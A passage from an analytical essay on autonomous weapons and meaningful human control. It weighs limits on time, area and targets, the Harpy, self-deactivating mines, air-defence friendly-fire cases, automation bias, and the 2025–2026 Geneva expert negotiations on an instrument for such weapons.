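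The weapon itself could also break off the attack. Ford sees no legal objection to this if the commander is reasonably certain that the system can do it. Marco Sassòli, a law professor whom Ford cites, thinks what counts is that either the system or the people using it can find out that the attack must stop. A system might do this with a sensor that recognises a protective emblem, but it is harder to see how it could judge proportionality, which no formula can settle.

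Lawyers also disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. On one view it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins at activation, because from then on anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in direct danger, even if the sensors haven't found them yet. They take this idea from a 1982 survey about mines, in which military lawyers generally felt that there is an attack whenever a laid mine directly endangers a person.

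The duty to cancel an attack applies throughout a three-hour search if the attack begins at activation, but only during the last few seconds, when there is little time to act, if it begins at detection. The rule makes more sense if the attack begins at activation, because there is still time during the search to learn that circumstances have changed.

### Limits on targets, time and place

Without a link to the weapon, the user has to limit before release how far conditions can depart from his assumptions. Boulanin and colleagues, Cook, and Ford have all proposed ways to do this. Their proposals overlap a good deal, and most correspond to a quantity in the model.

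| Quantity | Boulanin and colleagues | Cook | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | Avoid places with civilians, or keep civilians out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings | Judge the territory: open sea is better than city blocks | Choose where the weapon operates |
| Area | Confine the weapon to a specific area | Judge the size of the area | Set geographical bounds |
| Time | Limit how long the weapon is active | Measure from the loss of human control to the last possible strike | Set periods when the weapon may or may not operate |
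| False matches | Use narrow profiles and lists of places not to strike | Judge how well the weapon discerns its target | Test in the conditions of use |
| Harm from each mistake | Limit the weapon's effects | Prefer weapons that check the likely civilian harm | Choose a smaller warhead |

Boulanin and colleagues focus mostly on the type of target. They are least concerned, as is the ICRC in its position paper, about objects that are military by nature, provided this is unlikely to change during the mission. A bridge doesn't qualify, because it is a military objective only while it serves a military purpose. A weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile and a smaller area to compensate. Boulanin and colleagues think weapons aimed at people would probably need human supervision in all circumstances, because a fighter may surrender at any moment.

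They don't propose a maximum duration or area, and they say no single combination of limits would suit every situation. The model supports this view, since an hour over a desert may be safer than a minute over a town. But a treaty that only required armies to set suitable limits would be hard to enforce, because each army would judge for itself what was suitable.

Cook proposes that reviewers decide whether a weapon is under meaningful human control by assessing its time, geography and discernment together. A weapon that did badly on one or two of these would have to do very well on the rest. Cook usefully measures time from the point when the operator can no longer abort or divert the attack, which may be long after launch, to the last moment when the weapon could strike.

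Cook applies the test to the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, and it does well. It is out of the pilot's control for a few minutes at most, within about 100 kilometres and high in the air, and it pursues only the aircraft the pilot chose. A planned American vessel for hunting submarines does less well, because it could spend 90 days at sea without human contact. Cook suggests that it should report to an operator regularly, patrol a smaller area or attack a narrower range of targets. He treats it as an armed submarine, but the vessel that the Pentagon's research agency built was an unarmed surface ship for following submarines, so the example is best read as hypothetical.

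Cook's idea that strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another fits the model, because the quantities multiply. If very few civilians ever enter an area, a long mission may still be safe. Cook accepts that governments would exploit the test's grey area, but answers that lawyers already work with standards as loose as proportionality. They do, but the test has no pass mark, so two honest reviewers could give a weapon the same scores and still disagree about whether to allow it.

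Regular reports from the weapon are useful even if they are infrequent. They can't prevent a mistake that happens between reports, but an operator who receives a report at dawn, and knows that farmers are about to start work, can end the mission before the risk rises.

Ford discusses control through effects, space and time. A planner controls effects by choosing, for example, a 500-pound bomb over a 1,000-pound one. Ford points out that distance alone doesn't reduce control, since a cruise missile fired from 1,000 miles away may be more accurate than an artillery shell fired from ten. Similarly, he says a weapon deployed for months has no limit in time, but its user could have a high degree of control by programming it to operate only during short, fixed periods.

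Limiting a weapon to short periods of operation helps less than it seems to, because the area keeps changing while the weapon is inactive. If tractors stay for two hours on average and the other figures are the same as before, there will be an average of 0.4 tractors in the area at any given moment. A weapon that becomes active after a week and searches for one hour then has about a 6 per cent chance of a wrong engagement, compared with 2 per cent if someone had confirmed just beforehand that the area was empty. Short periods of operation help most when someone updates the information before each one.

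A decision can also lose its basis before any time limit runs out. Devitt imagines a drone that normally confirms a target using its own camera, a human operator and separate surveillance. If the enemy cuts its communications, leaving only the camera, the drone might have to withdraw. A designer could combine this rule with limits on time and place. The drone would then stop when its evidence became too weak, even if it had fuel left and was still inside its permitted area.

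### The Harpy

Cook writes that the Harpy can stay aloft outside human control for up to two and a half hours, slightly less than Scharre and Horowitz calculated. Its manufacturer has not been clear about how it works. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, reports that Israel Aerospace Industries told him in 2015 that a person was always in the loop when the weapon acquired a target, and that its current systems had no loitering mode. But the company's publicity described a weapon that loiters "for many hours" and attacks radars autonomously.

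If the publicity is right, the Harpy does reasonably well on the type of target, since most of the radars it is meant to attack are military by nature, but it does worse on time. Cook doesn't score it, but by his factors it would fall somewhere between the air-to-air missile and the 90-day vessel. It might well pass over open sea or desert, but probably not over a populated coast, because it can't detect what is near a radar.

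Suppose a matching radar starts transmitting somewhere in the area every two hours on average, and one in ten of these radars is beside a building full of civilians. The Harpy attacks the first matching radar it detects. The table uses these invented figures to compare a long search with a short one.

| Length of search | Chance of finding a radar | Chance that it strikes one beside civilians |
|---|---|---|
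| 2.5 hours | 71% | 7% |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 2% |

The shorter search is safer, but it finds far fewer radars, and one strike in ten still hits a radar beside civilians. An army that replaced one long flight with five short ones would gain nothing if nobody rechecked the area between launches. For a weapon that waits for its targets, a time limit helps mainly because someone has to make a new decision, with newer information, before the next launch. To reduce the share of bad strikes, the user has to choose an area where radars are rarely near civilians.

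*Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a survey for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, gives the Mini Harpy, a smaller munition from 2019, a range of 100 kilometres and a flight time of 120 minutes. According to the company, an operator approves the strike by video and can stop it until the last moment, but there is also a "fully autonomous" option. By Cook's measure, the time without human control could be a few seconds in the first mode and two hours in the second. The result for the same weapon therefore depends on which mode the buyer uses. An enemy who jams the link could also change the result, if the munition then continues its search alone.

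Kayser finds that smaller parts and longer-lasting batteries have allowed such weapons to operate for longer and over larger areas. Better sensors and software have also allowed them to recognise more kinds of object. In the model, doubling both time and area quadruples the risk. Better recognition could offset that increase, but only if it reduces false matches and armies don't use it to add new kinds of target.

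### Mines that switch themselves off

Governments have previously set time limits on unattended weapons. The Hague convention of 1907 allows contact mines that drift free at sea only if they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Over a century later, Cook counts time from much the same point.

The amended mines protocol of 1996 sets longer periods for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90 per cent must self-destruct within 30 days. As a backup, each mine must deactivate itself, usually because its battery runs out, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 could still be live after a month, and up to ten after four months. The 1997 Ottawa treaty banned anti-personnel mines for the states that joined it.

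These mechanisms can disable a mine after four months, which addresses the worst feature of older mines, that they stay lethal long after a war. Cook attributes more than 23,000 deaths in Afghanistan since 1979 to mines from the Soviet war, some of them years or decades after soldiers laid the mines.

They do much less for people who live nearby during the war. Suppose a scattered anti-vehicle mine lies on a road that one civilian lorry uses each day, and each trip has a one-in-ten chance of setting it off. The mine then has about a 95 per cent chance of going off under a lorry within 30 days. The time limit hardly helps there, because civilian traffic is frequent and the mine can't distinguish a lorry from a tank. Cook similarly finds that mines do very badly on time and discernment, and thinks anti-personnel mines could pass only in places civilians don't enter, such as the demilitarised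 zone between the two Koreas.

Fences and warning signs are meant to keep civilians out of minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues report that they were ineffective at reducing the danger to civilians. Plans to make an autonomous weapon safe by keeping civilians out of its area could fail in the same way. A navy may be able to enforce an exclusion zone for two hours, but a fence around a minefield has to last as long as the mines do.

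The 1996 protocol is less strict about scattered anti-vehicle mines. As far as feasible, they must have a mechanism that disables them when they no longer serve the military purpose for which the army placed them. In principle this is a better rule than a fixed date, because it ties the weapon's life to the reason for using it. But a mine can't detect when its purpose has ended, so someone has to guess the time in advance and set a timer. If the enemy withdraws on the third day, the mine can still blow up a passing lorry until the timer runs out.

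### Software that learned its own rules

In the model, the chance of a false match stays the same throughout the mission. This is fairly reasonable for a weapon that measures weight or heat, but much less so for one that recognises targets with machine learning. If conditions differ from those the software was trained on, the estimated error rate may be wrong from launch, which makes a short mission less of a safeguard.

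Ford describes two ways training can go wrong. People may label examples incorrectly, so the software learns to call some trucks tanks. Or the examples may all come from one kind of place, so software trained on tanks in woods misses tanks in a desert, much as the wolf classifier relied on snow. Ford notes that the software isn't malfunctioning in such a case. It is doing what it learned to do, so a check for technical faults before launch wouldn't find the problem.

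A good test result also doesn't guarantee that a decision made at release will stay valid. Ford imagines that the Harpy distinguished military from civilian objects 98 per cent of the time in dry, sunny weather. Its user couldn't infer from that figure how well it would do so at night or in rain or fog, whereas a bullet behaves much the same by day as by night.

Suppose fog raises the chance of a false match in the model from 10 to 50 per cent. The risk of a half-hour mission over 10 square kilometres then rises from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent, the same as for a two-and-a-half-hour mission in clear weather. The user can correct for this by reducing the time or the area, but only if he knows that fog has this effect.

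Finding out takes a lot of testing. If software makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 1 per cent. Testing it by day and night, in three kinds of weather (clear, rain and fog) and three kinds of terrain (desert, woodland and towns), means 18 combinations of 300 trials each, or 5,400 trials. Testers would have to repeat these for each kind of civilian vehicle that might resemble a target, and arguably after each substantial change to the software. The enemy can also paint, cover or rebuild vehicles in ways that no tester thought of.

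Learned software isn't always worse than a hand-written rule. If it cut false matches from one in ten to one in a hundred, the risk on a six-hour mission over 10 square kilometres would fall from 11 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Boulanin and colleagues report that some experts expect technical progress to overcome the present difficulties, so that users will need less control during an attack. Better recognition would let a user rely on his decision for longer, provided that testers had measured the improvement in conditions like those where he uses the weapon. But he wouldn't learn from it that the soldiers had left a house or that a bridge no longer mattered.

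Software that keeps learning during a mission is a more serious problem. A fixed classifier may follow a rule that nobody can state, but it gives the same answer to the same input, so testers can at least measure how often it is wrong. If the software changes after launch, their measurements describe an earlier version. Boulanin and colleagues note that some people call such weapons "unpredictable by design". Ford wants reviewers to ask whether a weapon learns in the field and whether all weapons of the same type have had the same training. If their training differs, a commander's experience with one may be a poor guide to the next, even on a flight of a few minutes.

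## Whether a person watching the weapon adds control

A user who worries that his information will go out of date can have someone watch the weapon after launch. With a video link, a supervisor might see the tractor that arrives an hour later, or notice that the soldiers have left the house. Leaving the weapon unsupervised after release gives up real control if supervisors usually catch such changes, but if they mostly confirm the machine's assessments, a careful decision before launch may be the better form of control.

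### Air-defence crews and the wrong aircraft

Air defence offers the longest record of people supervising weapons that can fire by themselves. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems and examines four of them in detail through incidents in which crews shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, collaborated on the study, and Bode and Watts both favour a treaty that requires human control.

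| Aircraft destroyed | Weapon | Deaths | Time the crew had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis, on the American cruiser Vincennes | 290 | About four minutes | The crew took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter |
| British Tornado and American F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot | 3 | About a minute (Tornado) | The system classified both aircraft as missiles |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Buk | 298 | Unknown | The launcher was probably working without its usual command vehicle and radar |
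| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | About ten seconds | The crew took an airliner for a cruise missile, by Iran's account |

Bode and Watts conclude that human control in such situations has become "meaningless". The systems work too fast for anyone to deliberate, are too complex for operators to follow, and place impossible demands on the people in charge. As engineers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling the weapon to monitoring it. Most of the time they have too little to do and their attention drifts. When something goes wrong, they suddenly have too much to do and must second-guess a process they no longer carry out themselves. Bode and Watts think this happened gradually, through successive upgrades, and that governments came to accept it without debating it.

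The study is good evidence that a person can supervise a weapon without having real control over it, but it can't show how often this happens. Bode and Watts chose incidents that ended in disaster, and nobody keeps a comparable list of mistakes that operators caught. In the Malaysian and Ukrainian cases, it isn't certain whether the weapon was in manual or automatic mode.

The Iranian case fits the conclusion least well, because the Aegis display correctly showed the airliner climbing and the crew misread it during a gunfight with Iranian boats. The system had also changed the airliner's track number without the captain's knowledge and given the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain of the Sides, another American warship nearby, had the same radar data but held his fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane. If the decision had been his,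 his judgement would have saved the 290 people on board.

### One minute in Kuwait

The first Patriot shooting is the best documented of these cases. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

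At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and got no reply. The track met every criterion for a hostile missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, instantly killing both men in the Tornado.

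The crew had obeyed their rules of engagement, which let them fire in self-defence. The board found that the mistake had many causes, most of which dated from before that minute:

- The criteria in the Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about.
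- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace.
- Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.

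According to the board, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the crew could have prevented these deaths by waiting a little longer. They had a minute, much longer than the few seconds people usually mean when they say air defence is too fast for humans. But they had no reason to doubt the symbol, and their training had discouraged them from looking for one.

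It is less clear how much the crew decided. The inquiry says they launched the missile. Bode and Watts write that the Army used Patriot in automatic mode during this war, in which the system can fire without further human action once an operator has set it to "ready". In a 2017 essay for the Washington think tank CNAS, John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, describes it as one of the first American weapons to apply lethal force with little or no direct human oversight.

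On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Several people could have objected this time, but the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Adding supervisors helps only if they have different information, because people who rely on the same wrong classification are likely to make the same mistake.

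According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully. The two wrong engagements amount to about one for every 20,000 friendly flights. But they were also 18 per cent of Patriot's eleven engagements, a rate described as unacceptable in a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report. As on the pilot's busy air route, nearly every aircraft in the sky was harmless, so even rare errors made up a large share of the shots.

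Nobody seems to have counted the shots that crews didn't take. Bode and Watts quote a reporter who was with Patriot units and said their screens sometimes showed incoming missiles that didn't exist. If crews ignored some of these false tracks, human supervision prevented mistakes that don't appear in the 18 per cent.

The Board criticised using a largely automatic procedure, suited to heavy missile attacks, in a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended more operator oversight and control. In a briefing, the Army also blamed training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes the briefing's finding that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

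Both forms of control failed in Kuwait. Engineers had set the criteria in advance, away from combat, and made them too broad. The crew were supposed to catch such errors but didn't. The case therefore doesn't support simply replacing live supervision with decisions made earlier.

### Why people defer to machines

Psychologists call the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement *automation bias*. Bode (2025) notes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that this bias grows stronger under pressure and stress, which are normal in war.

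Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the effect in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Students followed its wrong recommendations about 65 per cent of the time, even though their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted them.

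The students without an aid show that the task was easy enough. Having the aid made people less watchful, and this matters for anyone who counts a supervisor as a second safeguard. Suppose that a machine misses 5 per cent of events and a person working alone misses 3 per cent. If they checked independently, they would both miss very few:

0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent

But if the person misses 41 per cent of the events that the machine has missed, as in the experiment, the result is much worse:

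0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 0.02, or 2 per cent

The supervisor catches more than half of the machine's misses. But the pair misses about 14 times as many events as two independent checks would, and does only slightly better than the person alone.

In a more recent experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the military task of identifying aircraft, in some cases with advice from a human or a computer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The result suggests that a short introduction to a system could do more harm than good, although members of the public answering a survey may behave differently from a trained crew who think a missile is coming at them.

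Distrust can be just as deadly, as when the crew of the Vincennes disregarded a correct display. A good supervisor has to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, and Patriot crews could hardly learn this from training that rarely included false alarms.

### Approving a strike without deciding it

Wood uses this problem to argue that the human's position in the loop is a poor guide to who decides. Decision-support systems are programs that sort intelligence, predict what an enemy will do or recommend a course of action. They don't fire anything, and a person approves every strike. But if an officer accepts each recommendation without understanding it, Wood would call the program a will-offloading system. A combatant who carefully sets a weapon's limits may still be the one who decides, even if nobody supervises the weapon.

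One way to test whether an officer adds control is to see whether his decisions change the outcome. Suppose a program recommends 100 objects for attack, of which 90 are tanks and 10 are tractors. An officer who approves all 100 has made no difference, but one who rejects eight of the tractors and five of the tanks has made a large difference, although he still approves 87 recommendations. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that an officer is deferring to the machine. To find out, an army could mix known errors into the recommendations during training and count how many he catches.

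Wood is right that approval can be empty. But the people who set a weapon's parameters can also defer to machines. A planning program might propose the search area, choose the target profile and estimate how many civilians are nearby. A commander who accepted all this without reading it would release a weapon whose limits he had never considered. Wood could say that this commander has also offloaded his will. His distinction would then only separate careful users from careless ones, and would give no general reason to prefer decisions made before release.

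Planners have more time to check a recommendation than an officer approving a single strike, which should help them resist automation bias. But a planner who mistakenly accepts a bad target profile may cause a wrong strike on every mission that uses it, rather than just one.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz goes further in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. She rejects the assumption that a weapon is a neutral tool for its user's purposes. In her view, people who work within a network of sensors, software and displays become part of it. The system influences what they notice, which options they consider and what they regard as a good decision, so it gradually narrows their capacity for moral judgement. She groups the limits on these people as cognitive (how much they can take in), epistemic (what they can know about how the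 machine works) and temporal (how long they have to think).

Schwarz discusses ATLAS, an American project to help crews of ground vehicles find and engage targets three times as fast as they can by hand. The software gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, and the Army stresses that it can't fire the weapon. But someone else has decided what goes on the list and how quickly the operator is expected to work through it. He may never ask whether he should be attacking anything there.

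Her argument counts against Wood as much as against those who rely on a supervisor. If these systems shape judgement, they also shape the judgement of designers and planners, so making the decision earlier doesn't avoid the problem. Her argument also explains why better training alone may not be enough, since crews learn to think in the categories their displays use.

The argument is less convincing if it implies that human control is impossible. Maps and radar also influence what commanders notice, and few people conclude that commanders who use them have lost their moral agency. Schwarz can answer that AI does this to a much greater degree, and the Sides offers her some support, because its captain judged correctly without Aegis. But the Sides wasn't in a gunfight either, so this one comparison can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the danger. Bode's version seems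 easier to defend. She describes decisions as shared between people and machines along a spectrum, with some ways of working leaving people much more room than others.

### Stopping a weapon after launch

Most of this evidence concerns the decision to fire. Supervising a weapon after release is a different task, and people have sometimes done it successfully. During its war in Gaza in January 2009, the Israeli military published footage in which operators steered missiles away from their targets after civilians appeared. Diverting a laser-guided missile is fairly simple, because it homes on a laser spot that the crew keeps on the target, and the crew can move that spot to empty ground.

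These cases prove that a person can add control after release, which isn't possible with a bullet or a Harpy. We can't tell from them how often people do this, because an army chooses which videos to publish and has little reason to release the ones in which nobody noticed the civilians.

A video link to a weapon may help little at the end of its flight. On 12 April 1999, a weapons officer in an American aircraft used video to guide a bomb toward a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge just before impact, and at least ten people died. NATO's commander said the officer had less than a second to react, but NATO later admitted that it had shown the video at several times its real speed. A committee that reviewed the attack for the war crimes prosecutor in The Hague thought that, even on a critic's more generous estimate, the officer probably had less than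 seven or eight seconds.

An operator can respond to changes during a larger share of a long flight than of a short one. Suppose, for illustration, that he needs three seconds to recognise a civilian and decide what to do, and the missile needs another five to reach safe ground. He can do nothing about anyone who appears in the last eight seconds. If the missile flies for 25 seconds, he can respond to changes during the first 17, about two-thirds of the flight. If a loitering munition flies for three hours, he can respond during more than 99.9 per cent of it, provided that he stays attentive throughout.

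Live supervision is therefore most useful on long missions, where a decision made at release is most likely to go out of date, but people also find it hardest to stay alert on those missions. An army can reduce this problem by rotating supervisors regularly, or by having the munition alert them when it finds a possible target. Alerts bring back automation bias, because the supervisor then sees only what the software has selected, usually with a label attached.

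### Time, information, authority and a working link

Bode and Watts think that an operator has meaningful control only if he understands how the system selects targets and where it fails, knows the situation around him, and can scrutinise the machine's output instead of trusting it. He should also be able to abort the use of force. The incidents show what happens when one of these conditions is missing.

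The most obvious thing a person watching the weapon needs is time. A Tor crew with ten seconds can do little more than confirm or reject a symbol. But time by itself isn't enough, because the Patriot crew had a minute and the Vincennes crew had four, and both still shot down the wrong aircraft.

The supervisor needs information from a source other than the weapon, because if he sees only the software's classification, he can't tell whether it is correct. A view of civilian flight paths might have saved the Ukrainian airliner, which was flying in a civilian corridor. The British board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado.

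Authority includes the freedom to say no when others want to fire. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier in the Red Sea, and nearly hit another. Both crew members survived. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that investigators blamed a lack of joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the American Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. A junior officer who sees the error but expects a reprimand for delaying the shot adds little control.

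Giving the authority to someone far away also has a drawback. After the 2003 shootings, new rules required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the Air Force before firing. Hawley, quoted by Bode and Watts, says this "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission.

The link has to connect the supervisor to the weapon and to anyone whose information or permission he needs. In 2020 the Iranian crew fired without authorisation from their superiors, whom they had reportedly tried to contact but couldn't reach because of jamming or heavy network traffic.

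A supervisor prevents a wrong strike only if all of these conditions hold at once, so the chance that he succeeds is lower than any single figure suggests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the link works 80 per cent of the time, that the video shows the problem in 70 per cent of cases, that the supervisor notices it in 60 per cent of those, and that he has the time and authority to act in 80 per cent of the cases he notices:

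0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27

A supervisor would prevent about a quarter of the wrong strikes, or only a tenth if jamming cut the link's reliability to 30 per cent. Halving the length of the search would do more, preventing roughly half of the wrong strikes caused by tractors that arrive after launch. But an army can do both, and a supervisor may prevent wrong strikes that no time limit would, such as one on a soldier who surrenders in the first minute. A supervisor who can still stop the attack also makes it possible to fulfil the legal duty to cancel or suspend it.

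Jamming can cut the operator's link to a supervised weapon at any moment, as it often does with Ukrainian drones. Someone must therefore also decide before release whether the weapon should abort, continue to a chosen target or keep searching if the link is lost.

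## What governments have agreed about human control

In September 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva adopted the "elements" of a possible international instrument on autonomous weapons. The elements call for control and human judgment, but people may exercise that control indirectly, so an army doesn't have to watch a weapon throughout its flight. In November the governments that had appointed the group gave it two more years to develop the instrument and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

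Those governments, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), decide by consensus, so each text must be acceptable both to the states that want a treaty and to the United States, Russia and Israel, which opposed starting negotiations on one.

### The wording changed twice

The experts' texts no longer use "meaningful human control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states had come to see the phrase as too politicised. That is understandable, since a campaign group introduced it and others used it to argue for a ban. Wood doesn't think governments have given up the idea behind it.

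The replacement, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", had two advantages for sceptical governments. "Judgment" covers what a commander works out before launch, and "context-appropriate" lets the required control vary, so a ship's defensive gun and a drone that searches a town needn't meet the same standard.

The United States still objected in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, American diplomats called the phrase new, denied that the law of war required it and opposed joining judgment and control "in a single package". They wanted the group to spell out existing legal requirements and the measures that help armies meet them. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then moved the phrase from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about rules specific to autonomous weapons, according to *CCW Report, Vol.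 14, No. 1*.

In the last week of talks he proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript with no official standing, records the debate. Israel welcomed the change because the older order could suggest that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Britain also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one of several kinds of control that armed forces use. Pakistan replied that people set the search area, the duration and the target profile, and that a text calling only the judgment "human" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself.

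The adopted report uses the reversed phrase. Greece had accepted the phrase because another sentence made clear that human beings exercise the control, so the word order probably matters less than one would expect from the argument over it. The older phrase is still used outside the negotiated texts. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference, urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

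### The clauses on control

The Group of Governmental Experts set out a definition in its draft of 18 December, *Rolling text* (2025). The draft describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. If the draft had required a person to intervene in every engagement, it would have banned every weapon that fits this description.

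The clauses in the table come from that draft, and the group changed or cut parts of it before adopting its report. A weapon that nobody can contact after release could satisfy every clause, although some would restrict it severely.

| Clause in the December draft | Force | Could a weapon with no supervision after release comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use a weapon if they can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires in the circumstances | Prohibition | Yes, if the user knows how it behaves and what is in the area |
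| A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | "Should" | Yes, if the person does this before launch |
| Users can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | "Should" | Yes, if the weapon keeps to the limits by itself |
| The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | "Should" | Yes, if its instructions stay fixed |
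| People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it destroys or disables itself | "Should" | Yes, with a timer |
| The weapon operates inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects | "Should" | Yes, if it can tell them from civilian objects or none are there |

The prohibition is the strictest clause, and whether it applies depends on where the weapon is used. A Harpy might be allowed over the open sea but prohibited over a port. The draft doesn't specify how sure the user must be. Singapore argued in September that the law is forward-looking and doesn't require perfect prediction, and Canada suggested the wording "reasonably anticipated".

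The draft requires a way to deactivate the weapon "and/or" a self-destruct mechanism. For a weapon out of contact, "and/or" is the most important wording in the draft, because a weapon that had to have both would need a communications link. As written, a self-destruct timer is enough. A timer limits how long a mistake can continue, but it can't respond when a bus that was carrying soldiers picks up schoolchildren.

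The draft sets no maximum area or duration, unlike the 1996 protocol on mines, which gives periods in days. In September the ICRC cited this lack of limits as a reason not to weaken the clauses further, since they already leave armies plenty of room. An army could send a weapon across a province for a day and say that it had limited both time and area.

The clause on the number of engagements comes closest to the campaigners' demand that a person judge each attack. Norway explained that a weapon would stop after a certain number of strikes until someone authorised it again, which would keep the results in line with the commander's intent. With a limit of one, the operator could once again look at what the weapon had hit before authorising another strike, as a rifleman can between shots. The chair's September proposal left this limit out and kept only the broader idea of scale. Norway, Nigeria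 and the ICRC asked him to restore it.

On targets, the phrase "military objects" is vague and could include a house that soldiers are using but may leave before the strike. The ICRC wanted to bring back an earlier version that allowed only military objectives by nature, such as tanks. Read literally, the phrase also excludes people, because a soldier isn't an object. *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch's statement to the experts, called for an explicit ban on weapons that target people, so it evidently didn't rely on that reading.

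Governments also disagreed about whether an army has to take all these measures. The ICRC said they were a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though their details would vary. Israel called them practical tools that may help in particular circumstances, and Canada said they were not cumulative obligations. Norway praised the chair's new introductory sentence for describing them as neither mandatory nor optional. That wording made agreement easier, but two armies could follow the same text and take quite different precautions.

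### What the experts cut

The experts adopted their report overnight, formally on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated the day before. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version leaves out ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

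Cutting predictability and reliability most weakens the view that control is settled before release, because if nobody has to supervise a weapon, its user depends entirely on knowing what it will do. The report still requires some of that knowledge, however. When In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting for the November conference, he said it required that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of that meeting, also records the subjects France said were missing from the report, including legal reviews of modified weapons, technical standards for testing, and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

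Türkiye put on record how it understood the paragraph containing that last limit, so the limit was apparently still there hours before the experts adopted the text. Its removal matters for weapons that learn during a mission or relax their own boundaries. Wood and the ICRC both have serious doubts about such weapons, though for different reasons, so this was one of the less controversial rules. The general prohibition could still cover such weapons if users can't anticipate their effects.

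The report is better than many earlier definitions at settling whether a weapon sent against a whole class of targets is autonomous. According to another United Nations transcript, from the meeting where Türkiye spoke, In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" in the text means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the weapon picks its own doesn't count. So a weapon that Wood's combatant sends against every armoured vehicle in square D-14 is autonomous under the report, while one that can attack only a column he has identified presumably isn't. The characterisation also depends on what a weapon is capable of doing, rather than what its designers built it to do.

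### Whether control may end at release

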